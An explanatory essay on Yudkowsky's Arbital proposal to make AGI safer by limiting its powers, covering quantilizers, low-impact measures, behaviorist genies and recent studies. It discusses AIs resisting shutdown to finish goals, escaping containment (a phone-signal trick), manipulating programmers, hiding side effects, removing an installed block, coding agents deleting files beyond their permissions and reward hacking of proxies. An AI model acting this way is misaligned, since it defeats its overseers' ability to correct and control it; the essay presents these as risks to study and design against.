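# Limited AGI: Arbital's proposal to make an AI safer by restricting its powers

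## What the page proposes and why a weaker AI might be safer

Limited AGI is a proposal for making a very capable AI safer by giving it no more power than its work requires. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine that can learn a wide range of subjects, as people can. The name comes from *Limited AGI*, a page of about 360 words that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for Arbital, a website of linked explanatory articles, and last updated on 22 February 2017. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

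Arbital's co-founder Alexei Andreev recalls in *Arbital postmortem* (2018) that Yudkowsky brought him the idea for the site in the summer of 2014 and that they started work in January 2015. They hoped to build a better Wikipedia in which each page would explain one concept, and they most wanted to explain AI safety. At its height the site had only about a dozen regular contributors, and the original project ended in 2017. In February 2025 the team behind LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, worked with MIRI to move Arbital's public pages there, as the team announced in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*. *Limited AGI* is now on LessWrong, its sister site the AI Alignment Forum, and GreaterWrong, which hosts an older mirror.

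Yudkowsky wrote about a quarter of a million words for Arbital. He could keep this page short because related pages define nearly every term in it, and the argument makes little sense without those pages.

### Task AGI and Autonomous AGI

The "general" in AGI refers to breadth. Arbital's *Artificial General Intelligence* observes that bees build hives and beavers build dams, while a person can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure. An AGI would have the same breadth, extending to subjects it knew nothing about when its makers switched it on. Another page on the wiki, *General intelligence*, warns against treating AGI as a synonym for "human-level AI", since a machine could be highly general and still weaker than a person. The term "limited AGI" is therefore consistent.

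Arbital divides possible AGIs partly by who directs them. A Task AGI carries out a series of orders from people, each of which it can complete with a bounded amount of effort and resources. An Autonomous AGI pursues long-term goals on its own judgement. Its makers intend it "to neither require nor accept further direction", in the words of Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the first a genie and the second a sovereign, and Arbital also uses his terms.

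Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives four reasons why people might find a Task AGI easier to make safe:

- It can ask its users questions before and during a job. This helps only if the AI notices that an order is ambiguous.
- Its makers can limit its power, because it does not have to be as powerful as possible to do jobs of limited scope. An Autonomous AGI would presumably improve itself as far as it could.
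- Its jobs come to an end. To gain this advantage, the makers must give it goals that it can fully meet, so that further effort does not keep earning it a little more success.
- Its makers have less to explain. Telling an AI how to cure cancer without killing patients or causing other side effects is hard, but it may be easier than giving the AI a complete account of human values.

The same page suggests that choosing a Task AGI might reduce the problem only from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". It also warns of moral hazard. The users of a Task AGI have a powerful tool and face temptation for as long as they use it, whereas the makers of an Autonomous AGI face temptation mainly while they are building it. Yudkowsky advises researchers to think about the autonomous kind first, even if they never build one, because he worries that someone who starts from the easier design will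 dismiss problems too early.

In the discussion under the page, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also wrote for Arbital, questioned how much safety an AI gains by waiting for human orders. He compared a genie that behaves safely when people give it orders with an altered version that usually predicts what a person would order, acts on the prediction, and only occasionally asks. He argued that the altered version would fail catastrophically only if the original would have failed too or if the altered one predicted badly, and he expected most bad predictions to be harmless. An AI does not need a subtle grasp of human values to predict that its user would not order their own death. On this view, real orders add little safety and have a major drawback, because a person has to take part in every medium-term or long-term decision.

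Yudkowsky replied that getting a cautious genie to make a burrito looks a lot easier than getting an AI to predict everything people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making. He thought it more than 50% likely that an Autonomous AGI is a lot harder to build safely than a Task AGI. But he also thought it possible that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything one specifies at all, and that going from a genie to a sovereign adds perhaps 1% more. If so, the fourth advantage of a Task AGI, the shorter explanation, is small. Christiano's objection is mostly about asking questions and does little to weaken the case for limited power, since engineers could restrict the powers of a machine whether it predicts its orders or waits for them.

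### The argument for limiting power

Yudkowsky makes the case for limits in a single sentence. Taken apart, it has four steps:

1. A Task AGI has to do only jobs of limited scope.
2. A job of limited scope may need only limited power.
3. Power that an AI lacks cannot go wrong.
4. So its makers can reduce the danger by giving the AI only the power that its jobs need.

He leaves the third step unstated, though the whole argument depends on it. If the makers unknowingly give a subtly wrong goal to an AI that can redesign itself, run factories and out-argue its operators, the effects could spread anywhere. An AI that can do only what its present job requires has far fewer ways to turn the same mistake into a disaster. A large part of the idea's appeal is that the makers do not need to know in advance what the mistake is.

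The second step is weaker than it looks, and Yudkowsky himself qualifies it with "may". A job can have a clear end and still require enormous ability. Curing cancer, for example, would take more knowledge of biology than anyone now has, and an AI with that knowledge could do a great deal of harm using biology alone. Limits remove the dangers that come from power the job doesn't need, but the makers still have to get the AI's aims right to avoid the dangers within the job itself.

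A "weaker" AI could be weak in only some respects. Yudkowsky writes of "limited material and cognitive powers", and a designer could restrict one and not the other, or restrict either only in some areas. He does not define the two terms. In ordinary use, material power would cover what an AI can do in the world with machines, energy, money and raw materials, and cognitive power would cover which subjects it can model, which plans it can find and how fast it thinks. Arbital's behaviorist genie, for instance, would understand matter, perhaps well enough to invent nanotechnology, but would hardly model human minds.

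Limiting what an AI thinks about is the more unusual half of the proposal. People often restrict the material power of dangerous things, with locks, fences and fuel rations. Yudkowsky justifies restricting a machine's thinking with a design rule from elsewhere on the wiki.

### Directing, limiting and opposing

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* says that designers should build an AGI so that it never comes into conflict with its operators and no part of it ever looks for a way to defeat them. The reasoning is that everything a computer does follows from code that somebody wrote, either directly or through code that the program later writes for itself, so if a computation is trying to hurt its makers, they are responsible for starting it.

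Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* shows what the rule permits by imagining an AI that suddenly gets access to the Internet. If its makers have successfully directed it, the AI uses the Internet to do good, because it wants to and understands well enough which actions have good results. If they have limited it, the AI does nothing with the Internet, because they have not yet added it to the list of things the AI may think about. If they oppose it, they force it to stay offline by disconnecting its computers and putting the processors inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, in case the AI works out how to send mobile-phone signals by varying the way it reads its own memory.

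If we think of an agent as something that searches, these approaches differ in how they handle the search. An AI told to put one strawberry on a plate looks through the strategies it can imagine for one that ends with a strawberry on the plate. When the concern is Internet access, makers who direct an AI let it search for things to do online and accept whatever it finds. Makers who oppose it let it search for a way online and hope that it finds none. Makers who limit it keep the search from starting. Yudkowsky writes that for a limited AI the principle becomes "don't run the search" instead of "make sure the search returns the correct answer".

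To trust the search to return a safe answer, the makers must have taught the AI what counts as good and bad on that subject, and they must be right that it learned this. "Don't run the search" is a rule for subjects where they have not finished that work. Using it requires less of them and lets them admit ignorance.

By Arbital's definitions, a sealed room counts as opposition rather than a limit, because the AI inside is still free to look for a way out. The builders are relying on having thought of every route it could find, and they can never be sure that they have. The phone-signal trick sounds far-fetched, but a person thought of it, and the builders should worry about the routes that no person has thought of. Even if the AI never escapes, the builders have spent computing power on its search for a way out.

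The Arbital page still recommends physical barriers around the AI, and compares them to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor. Engineers build the shell in case the core melts down, but no sane plan expects a meltdown and relies on the shell to contain it. Designers should likewise work as if the AI will get Internet access at some unpredictable time whatever they do, and ask whether it would behave well then. Once the answer is yes, they disconnect the cables and add the metal cage. If the AI ever did try to escape, its operators should be astonished and look for the assumption that failed.

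A shutdown button is a harder test than the Internet. To direct the AI properly, its makers have to ensure that it wants the button to exist, wants the button to reflect the operators' decision, does not try to influence that decision, and wants only an orderly shutdown to follow. Simple attempts fail. An AI made to want the button to exist will want nobody to press it, and one made to want people to press it whenever they wish will try to stop them from wishing to. The limiting alternative is for the AI never to think about the button, which would remove all these requirements. The fallback is a big red lever that cuts the electricity.

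Arbital also describes "stabilizing" measures, which address ordinary engineering faults such as rounding errors and memory leaks. A sufficiently advanced AI would repair these faults in itself. An AI kept below that level might not, so its makers would have to do some of the maintenance.

Arbital calls putting the non-adversarial principle into practice a major open problem, because searches that people want tend to contain searches that they do not want. An AI that looks hard enough for ways to fetch the coffee will also look for ways to avoid being shut down, since it cannot fetch the coffee if it is off. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to make the same means useful, above all staying in operation and gaining resources. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* presents the tendency as a default rather than a law, so designers could in principle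 build an AI that does not follow it, but they would have to do so on purpose. The pull towards greater power is the first of two obstacles Yudkowsky lists on his page.

### Using the least dangerous thinking

The non-adversarial principle forbids searches aimed against the operators. It gives less guidance on searches that are risky but necessary, and for those Yudkowsky cites Arbital's *Minimality principle*. According to this principle, every bit of extra power in the first sufficiently advanced AI adds a bit of danger, so its builders should give it the least dangerous plan that would stop the next AGIs from destroying the world six months later.

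"Limited AGI" calls a plan "least dangerous" if it requires the least amount of dangerous thinking from the AI that carries it out, even if another plan looks safer from outside. A planner would normally choose the plan with the fewest risky physical actions. The page applies the same rule within the AI, which should use a dangerous but sometimes unavoidable kind of thinking as seldom as possible.

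The page's example is the question "How can I achieve this end using strategies from across every possible domain?" An AI that asks this about a plumbing problem might propose a plan that involves psychology, finance or the electricity grid, and its makers may never have checked how it behaves in any of those domains. So by default the AI would look for answers within a single domain. Searches across all domains would be rare and visible to the programmers, and each would need explicit permission. The operators would check the results before the AI went any further.

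The permission system is more modest than a ban. The dangerous search still happens occasionally, but people know when it happens and can review what it found. This safeguard depends on the operators' ability to judge a plan that draws on everything the AI knows, and the plans that most need checking will often be the hardest to check. The page also asserts the link between power and danger without arguing for it. Extra ability might sometimes make an AI safer, for instance by helping it notice that an order is ambiguous.

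Yudkowsky also connects limits to corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let its operators correct it, change it or shut it down. He suggests that an agent building a helper would probably want to restrict the helper's powers as a precaution if it knew the helper's goals might be slightly off, and that an AI that really understood its own goals to be unfinished would see why people had restricted its powers.

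## Limiting what the AI tries to do

An AI can be safer because it attempts less, even if it could do more. Yudkowsky's page lists three research ideas of this kind. Taskishness means giving the AI goals it can finish. Mild optimization means stopping once the result is good enough. Low impact means doing the job while changing as little else as possible.

Yudkowsky describes taskishness and low impact as hybrids of alignment and limitation. A plain limit takes something away from the AI, such as a subject to think about, while taskishness and low impact shape its goals. A tasky AI aims to do only a bounded amount, and an AI with a successful impact penalty does not prefer larger-scale plans. Developers have to get part of the AI's motivation right, which is alignment work, and the resulting AI does less. He calls mild optimization "a kind of very general Limitation", presumably because it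 would restrain how hard the AI searches for a better plan on any subject.

### Goals that the AI can finish

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" clearly doesn't meet this definition. The page also gives a subtler example from Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and the broomstick pours in water until the workshop floods.

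Suppose Mickey wants the job done by 1 pm and gives the broomstick this utility function, a score for each way things could turn out:

U = 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full, and U = 0 otherwise.

The broomstick can keep adding water even though the task looks safe, with one cauldron, one deadline and a top score that takes only a few buckets. It is an expected utility maximizer, so it picks the plan with the highest average score over everything that might be true. When the only scores are 1 and 0, that average is just the probability that the cauldron is full. The probability never quite reaches 1, because the broomstick's camera might be faulty or its memory corrupted. Suppose it is 0.999 and another bucket would raise it to 0.9999. The gain is only 0.0009, but U includes no penalty for water, effort or wet floors, so the broomstick has nothing to weigh against the gain and pours the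 bucket. The same reasoning applies at 0.9999, and there can be an endless series of plans, each slightly better than the last and slightly more work.

The remedy is to have the broomstick accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. Plans that score 0.96 and 0.9999 are then equally acceptable, so the broomstick can pick either one, carry it out and stop. Arbital tentatively classes this rule as a task ("we think").

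The threshold removes the AI's reason to keep improving its result without end, but it still allows harmful plans. Flooding the whole workshop also fills the cauldron with a probability above 0.95, and so does a plan that fills the cauldron by 1 pm and destroys the world afterwards. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, gives a similar case. Someone tells a clever AI to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% chance of success, and the first strategy it considers is to make as many as physically possible. That strategy meets the threshold, so the AI may adopt it. A threshold works well if the AI happens to think of the easy plans first, but its makers may have no way to ensure that it does.

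An AI's top-level goal is only one of many goals inside it. An AI given a limited task could still contain a part that tries to improve its use of memory "as far as possible", and that part would have no natural stopping point. Yudkowsky therefore wants the AI to be tasky at every level of its internal organization.

### Why "good enough" may not last

Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI told to paint one car pink. A mild AI paints the car and stops, without trying to "max out the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score". The main reason to want this is that hard optimization stresses every flaw in the design. If the score differs even slightly from what people want, a hard enough search will tend to find the places where it differs most.

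Work on language models supports the worry. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines the effect of optimizing harder for a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. The true result may improve at first, but it gets worse past a "hacking threshold". The paper proves that, under mild mathematical conditions, the true result either moves in one direction as optimization increases or changes direction once. There may therefore be a best amount of optimization, but designers can't identify it from the proxy, which keeps rising after the true result starts to fall.

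A satisficer is an agent that accepts anything above a threshold. In the post *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, argued against using one to build a mild AI, though it seems the obvious way to do so. His example is a satisficer that only needs to be 90% sure that it has built ten paperclips. If it can rewrite its own code, turning itself into a maximizer is an acceptable plan, because a maximizer would very probably get the ten paperclips built. Building a separate maximizer and handing over the job is acceptable for the same reason.

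Arbital describes this as a problem of stability. A satisficer approves of its own way of thinking, but it also approves of others, including some that are not mild at all. It could stop being mild without rewriting itself, because at many small steps in its reasoning, taking the highest-ranked option is as easy as taking a random good one. Similarly, a sufficiently clever person might get lazy and build an AGI because that is less work than doing the job. The AI's makers therefore need a kind of mildness that covers the effort of anything the AI builds as well as its own.

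*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, a later line of work, has the agent aim for an exact value, so if the target is 0.95, 0.9999 is a miss. This removes the one-sided threshold, though an agent could presumably still go to extremes to hit a number exactly.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more precise form of mildness in 2015, which she called the quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution γ, a list of possible actions with a probability for each. The probabilities could reflect how likely a person would be to take each action. The designers also choose a fraction q, such as 0.01. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and, starting from the top, collects them until their combined probability under γ comes to q. Call that set T. It then picks at random from T, keeping the relative odds that the actions had in γ:

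Q(a) = γ(a) / q for each action a in T, and Q(a) = 0 for every other action.

If the last action would overshoot q, only part of its probability counts. The quantilizer imitates the base distribution when q = 1 and approaches a maximizer as q shrinks towards zero.

Now let c(a) be a cost that the designers left out of the utility function, perhaps because they never thought of it. Assume only that it is never negative. The quantilizer's expected cost is

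E_Q[c] = (1/q) × (the sum of γ(a)c(a) over the actions in T)

and this cannot exceed

(1/q) × (the sum of γ(a)c(a) over all actions) = (1/q) × E_γ[c].

Adding back the actions outside T cannot lower the total cost, so the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of an action drawn from the base distribution.

If q = 0.01 and an action drawn from γ causes a disaster one time in a million, the quantilizer causes one at most one time in ten thousand. It reaches that figure only if every disastrous action lies in the top hundredth. A maximizer has no such ceiling, because it always takes the highest-scoring action, even if that action is disastrous. As with limits on power, the designers do not need to know in advance which actions are dangerous.

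No other strategy that protects as well as quantilization gets more expected utility. *When to use quantilization* explains that this is because the unknown harm might come from any action. If a strategy makes some action far more likely than it was in the base distribution, that action might be the one that causes all the harm. Even an AI rewarded for choosing common actions tends to settle on one action, and it has no protection if that action is bad.

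The bound also helps with stability. If a person doing the job would build a maximizer only one time in a million, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 will do so at most one time in ten thousand. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, presents this as a possible answer to the objection to satisficers. The answer depends on γ assigning a very low probability to building a maximizer.

Taylor and colleagues call the choice of the base distribution, γ, the main problem. A random action from γ has to be safe, and a random action from its top 1% has to be likely to do the job. The limit on the probability of disasters also applies to successes. If people acting as usual would hit on a cure for some cancer one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 succeeds at most one time in ten thousand. Designers can lower q to get more ability, but they lose protection at the same rate. The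 method suits jobs that people already do fairly well and would like done somewhat better.

A quantilizer's guarantee also weakens when it makes repeated decisions. If it makes three separate decisions, each with q = 0.01, and the danger lies in the combination, each decision can multiply the risk by up to 100. Together they can multiply it by a million, which makes the guarantee worthless against a one-in-a-million disaster. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to sequences of decisions by choosing a whole policy at once while constraining its unknown cost. It provides an algorithm that finds such a policy in polynomial time, so the computation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

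The guarantee also depends on the assumption that c is never negative. Ordinary human actions sometimes have large benefits that nobody wrote down. If those benefits balance large hidden harms in the base distribution, a quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones. *When to use quantilization* concludes that only plain imitation has a guarantee in that case.

### Changing as little as possible

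Neither a threshold nor a quantilizer gives the AI a direct reason to avoid flooding the workshop, but a low-impact requirement would. Arbital's *Low impact* argues that a list of bad side effects would be long, depend on human values, and probably have gaps. The idea of having fewer side effects might be much simpler, and an AI that avoided all large side effects would avoid the bad ones too.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, made an early attempt to turn this into mathematics. They give the AI the utility function

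U = u − μR

where u is the score for the job, R is a penalty for impact, and μ sets how much the penalty counts. They cap u, so that the AI cannot earn enough from the job to pay for an enormous impact, and leave R without a cap.

Armstrong and Levinstein measure the AI's impact by comparing the world with one in which the AI was never switched on. To make that other world a real possibility, they imagine sending the "on" signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. They describe the world by millions or billions of varied readings, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of R is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of readings. They hope that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them, and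 that the penalty would deter it before it began, since an AI already in control of the world could set the readings to whatever it liked.

Under this version, the AI could change the world a great deal without changing any single probability by much, because with billions of readings, any exact combination is extremely unlikely whether the AI is on or off. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that softer versions could also work, and offer several other measures, including how much evidence an ideal observer in the future would need to tell that the AI had ever been on.

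The broader difficulty is that an AI can keep a measure of change low in ways that nobody wants. Arbital's pages collect several:

- It freezes the world. An AI might spread across galaxies to hold everything near the state it would have had if the AI had done nothing.
- It hides its effects. Having painted the cars, it might alter people's brains so that nobody notices, an example from Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*.
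- It offsets the benefit. After curing cancer, it might kill enough people to keep the death rate where it was.

Exempting whatever follows from finishing the job would let people notice that their cars are now pink, or live longer once their cancer is cured. But if the AI used self-replicating pink nanomachines as paint, it would also exempt their further spread. People can easily tell these effects apart because they like the first kind and dislike the second. An AI that has to distinguish them in the same way needs to know human values, a requirement that low impact was supposed to avoid. As a more modest use of impact measures, Arbital suggests that the AI could list its plan's effects by size and ask its operators about the large ones.

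Armstrong and Levinstein propose a clever way to permit one particular large effect. In their example, a laser could deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. One AI, Alice, calculates the laser's horizontal coordinate, and another, Bob, calculates the vertical one. Alice cares only about worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so giving the right coordinate has little impact, and she gives it. Bob does the same, caring only about worlds in which Alice is off. The two coordinates together let the laser deflect the asteroid, though neither AI was permitted to have a large effect. The method fails if the AIs can move around and notice each other, and it has to be set up again for each task.

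For ordinary jobs, the operators could set the dial μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the safe range might be so narrow that a single step takes the AI from idle to dangerous. There may be no safe range at all if news of the AI's work would change economic policy or the future of AI, because any useful act would then have a large impact.

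A low-impact AI also needs to be mild. An AI that minimizes its impact as hard as it can will search through strange plans for one that reduces it slightly more, and that search is likely to find any flaw in the impact measure. Arbital describes an impact penalty, once written on a whiteboard, that was a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero. The AI would have spent all its effort making vast but extremely unlikely penalties even less likely. A mild AI would get its impact fairly low and then stop trying to reduce it. Mildness alone is not enough, because a plan that takes little effort could still have a huge impact, such as filling galaxies with pink cars.

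In comments on Arbital's list of open problems, Paul Christiano doubted that researchers should work out such measures by hand. He suggested that people reject plans with huge side effects and let the AI learn from those rejections, because he thought learning had a better record than hand-coding. The reply was that an AI might seem to have learned the idea perfectly in tests that resemble its training, and nobody would discover otherwise until it mattered.

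### Whether current models stop

Today's language models are closer to Christiano's picture, since they learn when to stop mostly through training. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with simple text exercises modelled on homeostasis, the way a body keeps its temperature or blood sugar near a set level. At each step the model saw how far a quantity was from its target and chose how much to add, while random changes pushed the quantity up or down. Its reward fell if it overshot. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each did ten trials of 100 steps in every exercise.

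Both models largely succeeded when they had one quantity to manage, but with two independent quantities both often pushed one far past its target, frequently after a good start. In one trial, GPT-4o mini held both quantities near their targets for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second and finished 227 units too high. In another, it began to increase the amount it added by 5 units at a time, from 15 to 20 to 25, and with a few interruptions it was adding 325 by step 99. It finished that trial 10,978 units above the target.

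Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose these trials to illustrate failures, and in others the models did well to the end, so the examples don't show how often models fail. Both models are also small and date from 2024. GPT-4o mini failed for a different reason from the broomstick. The broomstick keeps pouring because each bucket improves its expected score, but the model's reward fell as it overshot, so an agent that calculated its expected reward would have stopped. The researchers suggest, among other explanations, that a model starts to copy its own recent actions, which fits the steady climb from 15 to 325. The experiment doesn't show that the model secretly maximizes, but it does show that a model can be given a bounded target, meet it for a while and then overshoot it by more and more.

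*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) comes nearer to the problem of unlimited effort. In its experiment, agents had to answer questions using sources that sometimes kept failing. When told they had sixteen actions instead of eight, the agents typically answered at the sixteenth instead of the eighth. They roughly doubled their calls to a failing source but got no more answers right.

Coding agents edit files and run commands on a user's computer, so they can do damage when they overstep. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave such agents harmless jobs and counted how often they did things nobody had asked for, such as deleting unrelated files or rewriting settings. They ran matched versions of each scenario, with and without a statement of what the agent had permission to do. Anthropic's Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of cases with the statement and 17.1% without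 it. Removing the statement raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points for every underlying model they compared across products.

These agents mostly respected written boundaries but were less reliable when they had to infer them from the task. This is a problem for a Task AGI, because its users could never list everything it should leave alone. How often an agent oversteps also depends on the software around the model. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey that describes the same benchmark of 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, reports that Claude Code and other permissive products overstepped substantially more often than OpenHands, which asks the user before it continues.

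## Limiting what the AI can think about, and whether the limits hold

An AI with a modest goal can still think about anything while pursuing it. Yudkowsky therefore also lists the behaviorist genie, an AI with limits on what it can think about. It could understand steel, proteins and rocket engines in any detail, but it could model minds only with an approved set of simple models. The name refers to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, from a time when scientists thought it disreputable to discuss what goes on inside people's heads.

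### An AI that hardly understands people

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* links four dangers to an AI that understands minds too well:

- Mindcrime. A detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be conscious, so the AI could create and harm people merely by making predictions.
- Deceiving or manipulating the programmers. To talk its operators into something, an AI needs a good idea of how they will react.
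- Recursive self-improvement. An AI that can't think about minds in detail, including its own, would find it harder to design a better one.
- Modelling distant superintelligences. An AI might imagine a powerful alien mind so accurately that it starts to respond to that mind's threats.

The makers would still have to solve most of the other problems of building a safe genie. But Arbital counts this as one of the few known restrictions that might make an AI safer to build while leaving it able to do something important.

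In one design, the AI is powerful and may rewrite itself, but it detects when a problem is becoming one about minds and switches to approved models of people. Its makers would need those models to be certainly too simple to be conscious. They would also need a reliable way to detect every attempt to model a person, including attempts to model things that people partly affect, which covers most of the economy. They might need a "nonperson predicate", a test that certifies that a computation is not a person. The test must have no loopholes, yet pass enough computations for the AI to think. These safeguards must also keep working when the AI changes its own code.

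The other design is an AI that cannot improve itself and runs on algorithms its makers understand. They build up its abilities one by one and never make it good at modelling people. If human monitors approve each new subject, they can refuse to approve programmer manipulation and alien minds. Arbital points out that this takes a lot of vigilance, especially if the AI tries to open a new area of human-modelling every second and somebody has to check each one. Neither design looks much like a language model, which learns by predicting text that people wrote and so learns about people from the start.

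Paul Christiano commented on the page that the idea might matter one day but wasn't worth thinking about until researchers ran out of urgent problems. He would be shocked if people accepted such a massive loss of usefulness for safety. He thought they would do so only if every reasonable approach to controlling AI had failed and either the world or a group that had taken it over was very well coordinated. He also doubted that the restriction made the problem much easier. He argued that if an AI is more or less under control until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in some other way.

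His point about usefulness is hard to answer. Arbital concedes that the restriction would rule out several obvious ways for an AI to learn what people value, even when it only needs to interpret an order. His other point is weaker when the concern is mindcrime, which can happen without any loss of control. A perfectly obedient AI could simulate people in too much detail because its operators asked for a good forecast.

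### Leaving one thing out

*Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes an AI that does not model some part of reality, or models it only crudely. A behaviorist genie is a special case of this. If the exclusion is stable, the AI also has no goal of modeling that part. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to build a stable exclusion, and gave two examples of why it would be difficult.

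Suppose an AI is meant to predict everything in the world very well except what is in your basement. The basement affects the rest of the house. A freezer down there raises the electricity bill, and a leak shows up in the walls. An AI that tries to predict the bill and the walls will be more accurate if it builds something that functions as a model of the basement, so a simple ban on modeling the basement would probably still result in such a model, whatever its makers call it.

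The other example is a brilliant mathematician who must never know whether 333 is prime. The digits of 333 add up to 9, so anyone who knows the trick of casting out nines can see that 9 divides it. The mathematician would have to ignore the trick whenever 333 came up. They would also have to be careful when multiplying 3 by (100 + 10 + 1), because the answer is 333, which shows that 3 is a factor.

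Language models have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Unlearning means trying to make a trained model lose particular knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) criticizes the usual tests of unlearning because they check only the deleted fact, not the related facts from which a model could infer it.

Yudkowsky thought that real exclusions might not have to be this strict, because they would only need to serve their makers' practical purpose. An AI that knows its operators sleep at night and dislike loud noises has a model of them, but that model wouldn't help it manipulate them. The basement example is harder than the real problem because it demands perfect ignorance of one thing and the best possible predictions about everything else.

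Even a good exclusion could fail if the AI has a reason to remove it. The LessWrong post *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* describes a hypothetical AI whose makers have stopped it from thinking about distant superintelligences. The AI notices a strange block whenever it approaches the subject. Its makers appear to have installed the block to protect the AI, but an alien superintelligence could have done so and now be posing as the makers. The AI cares about the real humans, so it feels obliged to find out who installed the block, and it removes it.

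The post acknowledges that this is a single scenario with obvious objections. One is that the AI in the story wants to think about the forbidden subject and is blocked, which Arbital would class as opposing the AI rather than limiting it. The story is still a fair warning about designs that block a subject and hope that the AI will never have a motive to get around the block.

### The pull towards more power

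The first obstacle on Yudkowsky's page is that more power helps with almost any goal, so the makers would have to suppress power-seeking "all over the place". An AI that has to paint cars could use more money to buy better paint, a faster computer to find a better schedule, and a second robot to protect against breakdowns. Each part of the job gives it a separate reason to gain power. If the makers forbid it to buy computers, it may rent them. Arbital calls this the nearest unblocked strategy, because the AI moves to the closest plan that the rule doesn't cover.

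The makers can leave the shutdown button off the AI's list of approved subjects, but the button still exists, and the best explanation of what the AI observes will include it. For example, the AI may observe that on some days a person walks over to a certain wall and the coffee never arrives. An AI that looks for good explanations will tend to form an internal stand-in for whatever is on that wall. The limit holds only if none of the AI's other models reflect the button, or if none of its plans use the part that does. Arbital offers no way to guarantee either condition by dividing the world into subjects.

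Shaping what the AI wants, instead of limiting what it can think about, can also fail. An AI that has been told to fetch coffee, and that wants to shut down when somebody presses the button, might first build a helper to fetch the coffee after it shuts down. Knowing where a task ends is also not enough to keep an agent within it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that went beyond their assigned evaluation and joined activity they recognized as out of scope.

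### Cars, planes and drive

The second obstacle is that a general AI uses the same abilities to learn about cars and planes, and much of what it knows about engines and materials applies to both. If engineers had written a separate module for each, they could weaken the plane module.

Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint about proposals to remove an AI's "drive" or "emotion" so that it will lack ambition. These proposals presumably assume a mind with a separate part that supplies motivation. An expected utility maximizer, like the broomstick filling its cauldron, has no such part to remove, because it seeks power whenever it calculates that doing so would increase expected utility. He concludes that designers need a good understanding of an AI's internal processes before they can tell which abilities can easily be separated.

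Developers of language models have since tried to separate domains of knowledge. They can filter the training data so that a model never sees a subject, or try to remove the knowledge after training, which is called unlearning. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They used a list of key terms to flag documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. A weaker one used a trained classifier to restore some of them in the last stage of training.

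The filtered models did about as badly as random guessing on test questions that offered no list of options to compare, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtering was also hard to undo. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on the missing material, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after their initial training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid one of the leading examples of those later safeguards.

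A harder test is to remove one subject and keep a closely related one. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested this by trying to remove medicine and keep biology in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The method hid individual medical words and phrases instead of deleting whole documents. The largest model was no better at medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, lost a little ability in biology, and lost none in other subjects. Deleting whole documents was less effective, producing a model about as good at medical text as an unfiltered one trained with one-thirtieth of the computing power.

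Developers can separate domains fairly well if they act before the model has learned them. They can even create a separate module for a domain, which a general AI lacks by default. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved a small part of a network for biology while training it on Wikipedia. In each layer they set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units, which are small processing parts of the network. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved part, and after training the researchers set that part to zero. The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with an ordinary model, compared with 13 million for a model treated with a leading unlearning method. Strict filtering did equally well on this measure, but the model lost more of its knowledge of chemistry and medicine.

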